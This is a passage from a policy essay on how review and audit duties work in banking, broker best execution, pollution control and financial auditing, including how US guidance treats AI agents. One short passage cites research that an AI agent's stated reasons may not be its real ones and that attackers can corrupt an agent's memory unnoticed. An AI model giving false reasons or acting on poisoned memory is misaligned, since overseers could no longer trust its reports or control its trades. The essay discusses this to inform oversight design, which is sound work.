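| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage instead of the required 99% produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A regulator could catch more of these models by rejecting any with three or more exceptions, but that would still miss 12% of them and would reject 46% of the correct models.

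In the amber zone, a supervisor can act on evidence that suggests, but doesn't prove, that a bank's model is wrong. A model with 98% coverage is 2.6 times as likely as a correct one to produce exactly five exceptions, and about ten times as likely to produce exactly seven. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to encourage a bank in this zone to provide more information about its model before they act.

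### The price of a pattern

Exceptions affect how much capital a bank must have. Capital is funding from shareholders, which can absorb losses because the bank does not have to pay it back. Under a separate chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the bank estimates its trading risk daily and multiplies the average over the past 60 days by at least 1.5. Its capital must be at least that amount or its latest daily estimate, whichever is higher. The daily estimate is now based on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, but the multiplier still depends on how many times losses exceeded VaR.

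If a bank's average risk is $100 million, a fifth exception raises its requirement from $150 million to $170 million, and a tenth raises it to $200 million. The increases are meant to bring a weak model back up to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model covers 98% of days. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, the bank would have to multiply its VaR by 1.13 to cover 99%. Multiplying the starting factor of 1.5 by 1.13 gives 1.70, the factor that applies after five exceptions. The same calculation for ten exceptions gives 1.99, close to the 2.00 that applies.

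Extreme market losses are more common than a bell curve implies, a pattern statisticians call fat tails. The Basel Committee says concern about fat tails influenced its choice of increments, but the multipliers are so close to the bell-curve values that they may be too low for a bank whose losses have very fat tails.

No single exception is a breach, though the bank must document and explain each one. The consequences of repeated exceptions are known in advance. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the capital multiplier or may stop the bank using the model. US brokers have no equivalent schedule of consequences for a bad quarter. Under the Basel approach, some banks with correct models will have to hold more capital for a while because of bad luck, but this is much milder than a finding of misconduct.

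Several details make the test harder to game. If the bank cannot produce the VaR or the profit figure for a day, the day counts as an exception, so a bank can't avoid exceptions by losing data. The bank must also count exceptions twice, once using actual profits and losses and once assuming it kept the previous evening's investments, and use the higher count. This stops fee income from hiding a loss that the model failed to predict. A bank could still avoid exceptions by exaggerating its risk, but then its capital requirement would normally rise.

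The Basel Committee also sets a test for individual trading desks. A desk with more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, has to use a standard regulatory formula instead of the bank's own model.

Counting exceptions ignores how large the losses are. If VaR is $10 million, losses of $11 million and $500 million each count as one exception. The binomial calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent, but a market crisis can produce several in two weeks. A model might stay in the green zone through years of calm markets and then fail in a crisis, when the bank most needs it.

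Models of rare events are even harder to test. Banks also model the risk that companies whose bonds or shares they hold will default, and the standard for these models is 99.9% over one year. A correct model's estimate should be too low only about once in 1,000 years, so nobody could collect enough results to test it directly. The Basel Committee accepts this and tells banks to rely more on indirect methods, such as testing how the model responds to extreme scenarios, including ones that have never happened.

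### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, validation, monitoring and outcomes analysis, but gives banks much more freedom in how they do them.

The annual review is gone, and the timing of validation now depends on the model and how the bank uses it. Sullivan & Cromwell also note that the discussion of independence is shorter and the expectations for checking vendors' models are lighter. The new definition of a model covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules.

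Under SR 26-2, banks are to concentrate on the models that matter most, based on each model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio it affects. For a model that matters little, a bank may just list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it important. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

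The new guidance is also explicitly unenforceable. The Federal Reserve states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism," although a footnote says regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. SR 11-7 was not formally binding either, but it referred to "supervisory expectations," which banks had reason to take seriously. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations.

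SR 26-2 therefore describes most parts of a review regime but sets no direct penalty for failing to review. The lack of a penalty may matter little for a model that predicts loan defaults, since a bank that underestimates defaults loses its own money. It matters more for errors that mainly hurt customers, such as wrongly rejecting good borrowers in a small market. The bank has less to gain from finding those errors, and the new guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences.

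### Should the guidance have covered AI agents?

A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (its term for AI agents) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning system that estimates the chance of default. Banks are to use their general risk management practices to choose suitable controls for everything outside the guidance.

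The main argument for the exclusion is that any fixed framework would soon be out of date. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes this argument and adds that banks' existing risk management duties still apply. It also praises the new guidance for recognising that not using models carries risk. If examiners held every chatbot to standards meant for statistical models, banks might avoid tools that detect fraud better than their current ones.

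Agents also fit the old methods poorly. Outcomes analysis needs a prediction to compare with a result, and an agent that changes a customer's address has not predicted anything. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of research on AI agents that trade, identify three assumptions behind existing oversight that such agents break:

- Someone has written down the logic behind a decision, so a reviewer can inspect it. An agent gives its reasons in ordinary language, and they may not be the real ones.
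- The system's state is the firm's own record of its positions, which staff check every day. An agent can keep beliefs in its memory that affect later trades, and an attacker can corrupt them without setting off the usual risk controls.
- A validated version behaves the same way on the same inputs until the firm changes it. Agents do not reliably repeat their decisions, and a vendor may update the underlying model after the bank has validated it.

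These are good reasons to change validation methods, but weaker reasons to exclude agents altogether. A bank can list its agents, name someone responsible for each and have independent staff challenge them without running a backtest. Ren and colleagues treat trading agents as models that need this kind of oversight, and try to work out what evidence it would require. The industry had not uniformly asked for an exclusion either. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the government to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI and to take a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach."

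The critical American Banker article accepts that SR 11-7 was a bad fit for large language models, the text-generating models behind most agents, but objects that regulators removed the old framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and challenges its agents, but the bank will have to guess what answer would satisfy them. The article also warns that when several agents work on one process, an error by one becomes the input of the next. This problem is serious, but traditional model risk management partly covers it. Both the old and new guidance tell banks to consider risk across all their models together, and SR 26-2 specifically mentions interactions among them.

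Attorneys general have asked Congress for stricter oversight, whereas the banking agencies spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing risks from AI, has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). Those policies limit examiners in general, but the limits matter more where there is no specific guidance to fall back on.

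Britain and Canada have chosen to include AI in their model risk guidance. Britain does so in supervisory statement SS1/23, which regulators amended in April 2026, and Canada in Guideline E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article from the consulting firm CRA, describes international approaches as "increasingly divergent." A bank operating in all three countries may find it easiest to follow the broader rules everywhere. The British and Canadian choices weaken the claim that AI changes too quickly for model risk guidance to cover it, though they do not show that the resulting reviews will work.

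### What bank examiners are doing in the meantime

When the US agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future." In July, CRA still described the request as planned, and there was no sign of it by early December. In November, regulators extended the deadline for a separate consultation on the risks of relying on outside suppliers (Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026)).

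Regulators do still supervise banks' AI systems, however. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by June examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that regulators were increasing their scrutiny. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

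State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the regulators' umbrella group had given examiners more specific help by publishing questions, lists of documents and risk tiers they may use when they look at a bank's AI.

The OCC partly filled the federal gap on 4 November with a framework for its own examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to other models. The framework bases the strength of controls on the harm a failure could cause rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may therefore need closer control than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This seems a better way to sort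 agents than SR 26-2's definition of a model, which would exclude most rule-following software regardless of what it was allowed to do.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that some older model risk principles "may be instructive" under the framework, but that a bank may adjust how often it reviews a system and how independent the reviewers are. Relevant factors include the possible harm, how quickly the system changes and whether it gives different answers to the same question. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, which a simple count of errors would miss. But the framework creates no enforceable standards, so a bank would not violate it by running payment agents without reviewing them. To act against the bank, the OCC would have to show that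 it had broken a law or was being run unsafely.

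## Do review duties improve results, or only produce paperwork?

A firm can hold every review meeting its regulator requires and learn little from them. Folio Investments, a small US broker that Goldman Sachs bought in 2020, had a best execution committee that met every quarter from at least January 2017. In February 2026 FINRA fined the firm $1.3 million, largely because the committee had only examined the venues Folio already used. Cases like this are a reason to suspect that review duties mainly produce minutes and charters. The best evidence that they improve results comes from factories, where requiring plants to study their own pollution seems to have reduced it.

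### Folio's quarterly committee

Folio served investment advisers and their clients. Twice a day it combined nearly all its customers' orders for a given stock into one large buy order and one large sell order, and sent them out for execution. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Hits Goldman's Folio With $1.3M Fine* (2026), which quotes FINRA's order at length, puts the volume at about 440 million shares a year. Until 2022 nearly all the large orders went to one trading firm and nearly all the small ones to another, and both firms paid Folio for them. In late 2022 Folio began sending a substantial portion to an affiliate.

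Nicholson's *FINRA Fines Goldman Sachs-Owned Broker-Dealer $1.3M for Best Execution Failures* puts the payments at about $4 million between 2017 and 2024. The affiliate paid nothing for the orders it received, according to Goldman Sachs' *Fourth Quarter Report 2022*, though it could earn money by executing them.

FINRA (2026) found that the committee never compared Folio's results with what competing markets could have offered. The committee looked at price improvement but not at the other factors on FINRA's list, such as speed. It also failed to separate orders by type or size, which mattered a great deal because the two trading firms received orders of different sizes. One firm could have shown more price improvement per share simply because small orders are easier to fill. Even a breakdown by size would not have helped much, since hardly any large orders went to the small-order firm. Folio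 needed outside data or a trial that swapped some orders between the firms.

Folio's written procedures did not mention the committee until April 2021. The firm then adopted a charter for it, but the procedures still did not explain how to weigh the factors, how to evaluate competing markets, or when to move orders elsewhere.

Folio breached both the main best execution rule and the paragraph on periodic review, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $1.3M fine on Folio Investments*. FINRA did not have to show that any customer lost money. Its published findings contain no estimate of loss, and the sanctions include no repayment. FINRA orders repayment when it can work out a sum. On the same day, it settled with another broker, Altruist Financial, which had to pay customers $142,851 plus interest for fees they would have earned by lending out their shares.

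Folio's trading firms may have been the best available, but nobody can tell from its reviews because Folio never compared them with others. If a regulator had to prove a loss before it could act, brokers would have a good reason not to check for losses.

The size of the fine is harder to defend. It comes to about 0.03 cents for each share Folio routed from 2017 to 2025. If customers did worse than they should have by more than that per share on average, they lost more than Folio paid. The fine was about a third of the payments Folio received. If an honest comparison would have forced Folio to give up more than a third of that revenue, skipping it was profitable even after the fine, leaving aside legal costs and embarrassment. A senior executive must also certify within 120 days that Folio has fixed its supervision, which may matter more than the money.

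### Interactive Brokers and Robinhood

Interactive Brokers, a much larger firm, agreed to a $3.5 million fine in December 2023. FINRA (2024) found that before the firm formed a best execution committee, its reviews were ad hoc and poorly documented, and it did not regularly assess competing venues. Its procedures did not specify how to conduct a review, which statistics to examine, how to record the work, or when to send orders elsewhere.

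The missing reviews concerned practices that could have hurt customers. Interactive Brokers sent orders first to venues that advertised prices at least one cent better than the best public quote, without reasonably evaluating whether venues that did not advertise would have given an even better price. At the end of certain months, it also rerouted some orders to earn volume rebates from exchanges, without properly checking how this affected customers. And it passed about 10.4 million customer transactions through two other brokers without reasonably reviewing whether customers would have done better if it had sent the orders directly. FINRA's summary gives no figure for customers' losses in this case either.

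The Robinhood case is more informative because the SEC estimated the loss. The facts come from its settlement order, *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020). Robinhood, like Folio and Interactive Brokers, settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Robinhood charged no commission and earned most of its money from payment for order flow. When it negotiated with trading firms in 2016, some of them warned that higher payments to Robinhood would leave less money for price improvement. According to at least one of these firms, large retail brokers typically took about 20% of the combined value of the payments and price improvement and left about 80% to their customers. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse, with about 80% for itself and 20% for its customers.

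Robinhood also had a best execution committee. It met at least monthly, included the company's general counsel, and noticed from October 2016 that customers were getting little price improvement. It did not compare the figures with those of other retail brokers until October 2018.

In 2017 Robinhood built a smart order router that sent each order to whichever trading firm had given the most price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. The router chose only among firms that had agreed to pay Robinhood's high rates, so even its best choice came from a poor set of options. When one trading firm said in mid-2017 that it would pay only a lower rate, Robinhood stopped sending it orders. This is a warning for FINRA, which is now asking whether a smart order router could count as order-by-order review.

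Once employees started comparing Robinhood with its competitors, they quickly saw that it was worse on most measures. A fuller internal analysis in March 2019 found that its share of orders with price improvement was far lower than its competitors', "no matter how we cut the data." For most orders of more than 100 shares, customers would have been better off paying another broker's commission of about $5. On orders of more than 500 shares, they did over $15 worse on average than they would have at competitors.

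Senior staff knew about this analysis, but the committee did not take appropriate steps to assess whether Robinhood was meeting its duty. Since October 2018, Robinhood's website had claimed that its execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers. The company removed the claim only in June 2019, after SEC examiners questioned it.

The SEC put the loss at about $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, after subtracting the commissions that competitors would have charged. The figure covers "certain" orders, so it may leave out customers with small orders who saved more on commission than they lost on price. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty, which also covered its misleading statements about how it made money. Even with a measured loss, Robinhood breached its duty of best execution by failing to review properly, and the loss was evidence of how much that failure mattered.

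### The sceptics

The accounting scholar Michael Power set out the classic sceptical case in *The Audit Society* (1997), writing mainly about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors cannot observe every operation or lesson, so they check whether the organisation has a system for controlling its own quality. The organisation then builds a system that auditors can check. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. The paperwork can become disconnected from the work, so that the organisation passes its audit without changing what it does. Or the audit can change the work itself, as staff start doing what is easy to document instead of what is useful.

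Folio is a fairly clear example of a firm that documented its reviews without making them useful. Its committee met, reviewed statistics and later had a charter, but its reviews could never have shown that a competing venue was better. Taglich Brothers, a small broker that FINRA fined $60,000 in February 2026, is a more extreme example. It had no written procedures for a new rule on advice to retail customers until two years after the rule took effect, when it wrote some during a FINRA examination. The part on conflicts of interest merely repeated the rule.

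Power's argument explains how audits become empty, but not how often. It also proves less about audits in general than it seems to, because an examiner can check the work itself, not just the system. FINRA did this with Folio when it asked what the committee had compared.

Many areas of US law reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that many may be only for show. Courts and regulators have trouble telling a good programme from an imitation. If both reduce liability equally, a company will rationally choose the cheaper one. Misconduct is then deterred too little, and companies spend a lot on programmes that do not work.

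Some of the evidence against compliance programmes has a statistical problem, because companies often adopt them after getting into trouble or because their business is risky. If companies with programmes break the law as often as companies without them, a simple comparison cannot show whether the programmes are useless or are holding down what would otherwise be a higher rate.

Krawiec's point about incentives seems logically sound to me regardless of the data, but it applies most strongly where having a programme protects a company from liability.

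Folio's committee gave it no such protection. FINRA is considering safe harbours for brokers with a documented review method. These would bring best execution closer to the system Krawiec criticised.

Enforcement cases cannot show how often reviews work, because regulators publish the failures. MLex's *Webull fined $4.2 million by Finra for anti-money laundering compliance failures* reports that the fine was partly for not implementing a best execution programme. A broker that finds a better venue in its quarterly review and moves its orders there generates no case. To learn whether a duty to review improves results, a researcher needs to measure results at firms with the duty and at similar firms without it.

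### Pollution planning

Toxic chemical regulation comes closest to meeting those conditions. In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required factories to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk, without specifying what to change or by how much. Factories in every state had to report their releases to a federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used these reports to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants.

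Suppose, with invented figures, that average releases fall from 100,000 pounds to 70,000 in states with a planning law, and from 100,000 to 80,000 in states without one. Releases fall by 20,000 pounds even without the law, so only the remaining 10,000 pounds of the 30,000-pound cut can count as its effect. This comparison works if average releases in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

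Bennear found that plants under the planning laws had larger decreases in total pounds released. They were also more likely to engage in source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards. This makes the first finding more believable because it suggests how planning could have reduced releases.

Evaluations need a comparison group. Under the 33/50 Program, a voluntary federal scheme, the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half. Releases fell, which would have looked like success to anyone studying only the participants, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) found that participation in the program was not the reason.

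Bennear's evidence has limits too. States chose whether to adopt a planning law, and those that did may also have been pushing their factories to clean up in other ways. The plants reported their own releases, and pounds are a crude measure of them because a pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another.

Self-reporting is probably the most serious of these problems. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of state programmes and the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, also found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution. But it concluded that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory that expects a check may start reporting pollution it used to leave out, so its figures get worse even as its conduct improves. Factories can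 also improve their figures by underreporting if they don't expect a check.

Counting activity does not avoid the difficulty. Factories carried out 370,000 source reduction projects between 1991 and 2012, according to *The Impact of Pollution Prevention*, but a planning law could raise such a count by encouraging firms to name and record small changes.

Even with these limits, Bennear's finding is good evidence against the view that planning duties only produce plans, especially because some of these laws did not require firms to carry out their plans.

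The same approach may achieve less elsewhere, however. What a factory learns from planning may save it money, because wasting fewer chemicals means buying fewer. A broker that finds a better venue may have to give up payments, while its customers get the better prices. As with banks' loan models, a firm that deploys an AI agent could be in either position. A shop gains by finding refunds its agent should not have paid, but not by finding refunds the agent wrongly refused. The pollution studies are therefore weaker evidence about reviews whose findings would cost the firm money.

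### Food safety

The 1996 rule that required meat and poultry plants to analyse their own hazards is harder to evaluate. The US Department of Agriculture found *Salmonella* less often in most types of raw meat and poultry in its tests from 1998 to 2000 than in its surveys before the rule. This is encouraging, and the result does not depend on what plants chose to report, because the government collected the samples itself.

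But the government also tested plants against the rule's limits for *Salmonella*, so a plant might have become cleaner because it had studied its hazards or because it knew its chickens would be tested. All plants eventually came under the rule, which left no lasting comparison group. Large plants had to comply two years before the smallest ones, but large and small plants differ in too many other ways for comparisons during that period to isolate the rule's effect.

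The food results therefore support combining self-review with outside testing more than they support self-review alone. This may be enough for a regulator, since it can use both.

### When a review can find something

Coglianese and Lazer say that ambiguity about what counts as "good management" complicates this kind of regulation. The failed reviews help clarify the term because they show fairly concretely what was missing.

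A review needs a benchmark that could show the firm to be wrong. Folio compared its chosen venues only with each other, and Robinhood's router did much the same. Reviews under other rules have had a similar flaw. A supervisor at J.P. Morgan Securities had to review weekly reports on the firm's filings about new municipal bonds, but the reports focused on whether the filings were on time and included nothing about their accuracy or completeness. FINRA found inaccurate or incomplete filings for 718 bond offerings.

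Supervisors at Elevation, a small trading firm, reviewed its trades every day. They should have been checking for spoofing, among other things, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand. FINRA found that the list they reviewed contained only completed trades. The cancelled orders were not on it, so the supervisors could not have caught spoofing however carefully they read it.

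Robinhood shows that a good benchmark is not enough. By March 2019 it had a thorough comparison with its competitors, and the committee still did not respond properly. The SEC seems to have drawn the same lesson, because the settlement dealt with what happens after a comparison as well as with the comparison itself. Robinhood had to hire an independent consultant to make sure that its procedures required three kinds of work:

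- regular comparison of its payments for order flow with those of other retail brokers
- regular comparison of its execution quality with theirs, taking account of the type and size of order
- regular assessment of whether any shortcomings meant that it should renegotiate its payments or send orders elsewhere

The consultant also had to check whether Robinhood had documented that it was following these procedures and that it had changed where it sent orders when the analysis warranted it. A record of changed decisions is much harder to fake than a record of meetings. It is imperfect evidence of good reviewing, because a firm with excellent venues may rarely need to change anything, but a committee that meets for nine years without changing where any orders go should have to explain why.

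Someone outside the firm then has to ask for that explanation. The examiner can read the minutes, which is quick, or check the firm's conclusions against some of the underlying results. The case of Instinet, a broker that agreed to pay $1.2 million in February 2026, shows why checking the results is worth the extra work. Its software flagged possible spoofing before the market opened, and its first-level reviewers closed substantially all of these alerts without further action. On paper, a person had reviewed each one. The alerts might all have been false alarms, but an examiner can only find out by reopening some of them.

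Outside examination can also be very slow. Interactive Brokers' failures lasted from January 2014 to February 2023, according to FinanceFeeds' *FINRA fines Interactive Brokers $3.5m for best execution violations*, and Folio's lasted from January 2017 to the end of 2025. FINRA's case numbers for the two firms begin with 2014 and 2017, which appear to be the years it opened the cases. If so, both firms kept reviewing badly for about nine years after FINRA started looking. Folio's committee had no comparisons with outside venues, which an examiner would have discovered by asking for one.

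## Who should do the reviewing, and who checks the reviewer?

Four kinds of reviewer can check a firm's work: the team that does it, a separate unit inside the firm, an outside auditor paid by the firm, and a public examiner. The operating team knows the most but has the most to lose from finding a fault, while a public examiner has little to lose but knows much less. Most review regimes use several kinds of reviewer. The outside auditor seems the hardest to get right, because the firm it reports on is also its customer. The largest American AI developers have just promised to hire such auditors.

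### What each reviewer can see

| Reviewer | What the reviewer can see | Who pays | Why the reviewer might go easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Everything, including what nobody wrote down | The firm | The faults are its own |
| Independent unit in the firm | Internal records and staff | The firm | Its members' careers depend on the firm's managers |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Usually the firm | It wants the firm to hire it again |
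| Public examiner | Whatever the law lets it demand, at a few firms at a time | Taxpayers or a levy on the industry | It is short of time and rarely suffers for missing a fault |

In the shop whose AI agent handles refunds, the staff who run the agent may know that it wrongly refused a run of refunds because the order database failed on Tuesday. An outsider might take weeks to work that out. But if the staff earn a bonus for keeping refunds low, they have little reason to look for wrongful refusals. The shop could have a second AI model do the review, but somebody would still have to choose that model and check its work.

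A separate review unit knows less than the operating team but has better incentives. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency, a company that grades how likely borrowers are to repay. One team at the agency rated complex bundles of debt for clients, and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore already employed people who could see the problem. But finding a fault did not guarantee that anyone would act on it, as at Robinhood, where staff knew that customers were getting poor prices.

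Who pays the reviewer matters too. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

A public examiner does not depend on the firm for business and can often demand records that a private auditor would have to request. Its usual weakness is limited capacity. FINRA, which is funded by the brokers it oversees but can fine them, apparently took about nine years to finish its case against Folio.

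### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to organise outside auditing comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state pollution board.

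The written safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. A factory that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

Hardly anybody trusted the results. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them. Industry groups went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

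Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and divided them at random. The 240 factories in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the rules changed in four ways:

- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use that auditor.
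- Payment from a central pool. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from the study's funds, enough to cover the real cost of the work and leave a small profit.
- Back-checks. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

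Even a 20% chance of a back-check at each factory is a serious threat to an audit team that routinely fakes its readings. The old rules allowed a team to audit up to 15 factories a year. If a team faked its readings at all 15, and back-checks were independent, its chance of avoiding every one would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

### Effects on reporting and pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of the control factories without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the back-checkers' measurements under both systems.

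Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They said 93% of control factories met the limit for soot and other particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, while back-checkers found only 19% in that range. Readings in that range let a factory pass without looking suspiciously clean.

Across all the pollutants, the estimates imply roughly these figures:

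| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit on the back-check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Under the new system, auditors still reported 39% of the particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

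Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the factories where the new rules applied. So the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try. The Gujarat result is encouraging because there, at least, the same firms became much more truthful when they had an incentive to be.

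The factories also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits, and nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the factories that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, and many stayed over the limit.

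How the board punished polluters probably explains this. When it found a factory polluting at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Truthful audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the board was willing to punish the violations they revealed.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the control group, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues believe the extreme readings were real, because those factories had histories of violations and their other samples were also bad. They put the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive.

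The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some weaker evidence on the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began, but it did not jump in the control group.

Each part also probably depends on the others. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could pocket the money or pass some of it back to the factory. If auditors were back-checked but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old fee, the auditors could not have afforded to do the work.

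The trial lasted only two years, and back-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system became permanent. Checking was also unusually easy, because a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instrument.

### The overseer of US financial auditors

Publicly traded American companies have paid their own auditors for much longer. Each company must have an outside accounting firm of its choice examine its accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits and kept large debts out of its accounts.

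Andersen collapsed too. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports AI audits, uses this case in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* to illustrate how reputation keeps auditors honest, since a single fraud can destroy an audit firm. That is true, but Andersen had just as much reputation to lose before the fraud came out, and it signed the accounts anyway. The partner responsible for one big client may care more about keeping that client than about a small risk to the whole firm.

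The accounting profession's system for checking auditors relied on the large firms to review one another. Each firm knew a competitor would review it in turn, so none had much reason to be harsh. Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the SEC. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, and it can investigate and fine them. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the smaller ones at least every three years. Its money comes mainly from compulsory fees on public companies, so an audit firm cannot punish it by withholding payment.

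The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor. But companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The United States therefore has something like Gujarat's back-checks, but it does not assign auditors randomly or pay them from a central pool.

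More than 20 years of public inspection have not made deficient audits rare. In 2024 the PCAOB concluded that in 39% of the audits it examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the rate was 20%, down from 26%. These rates overstate the problem somewhat because the board deliberately picks many of the riskier audits. A deficient audit also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

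That does not mean inspection fails, because nobody has comparable figures from before 2002. Phillip Lamoreaux made a better comparison in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Some foreign countries let the board inspect their auditors of US-listed companies, and others refused. Auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but the result fits what happened in Gujarat.

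Inspectors need to keep their plans secret from the people they inspect. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of which audits it planned to examine, and used them to improve the paperwork before the inspectors came. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, which also covered cheating on training exams. The researchers in Gujarat made their back-checks unannounced for much the same reason.

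### New audit requirements for AI developers

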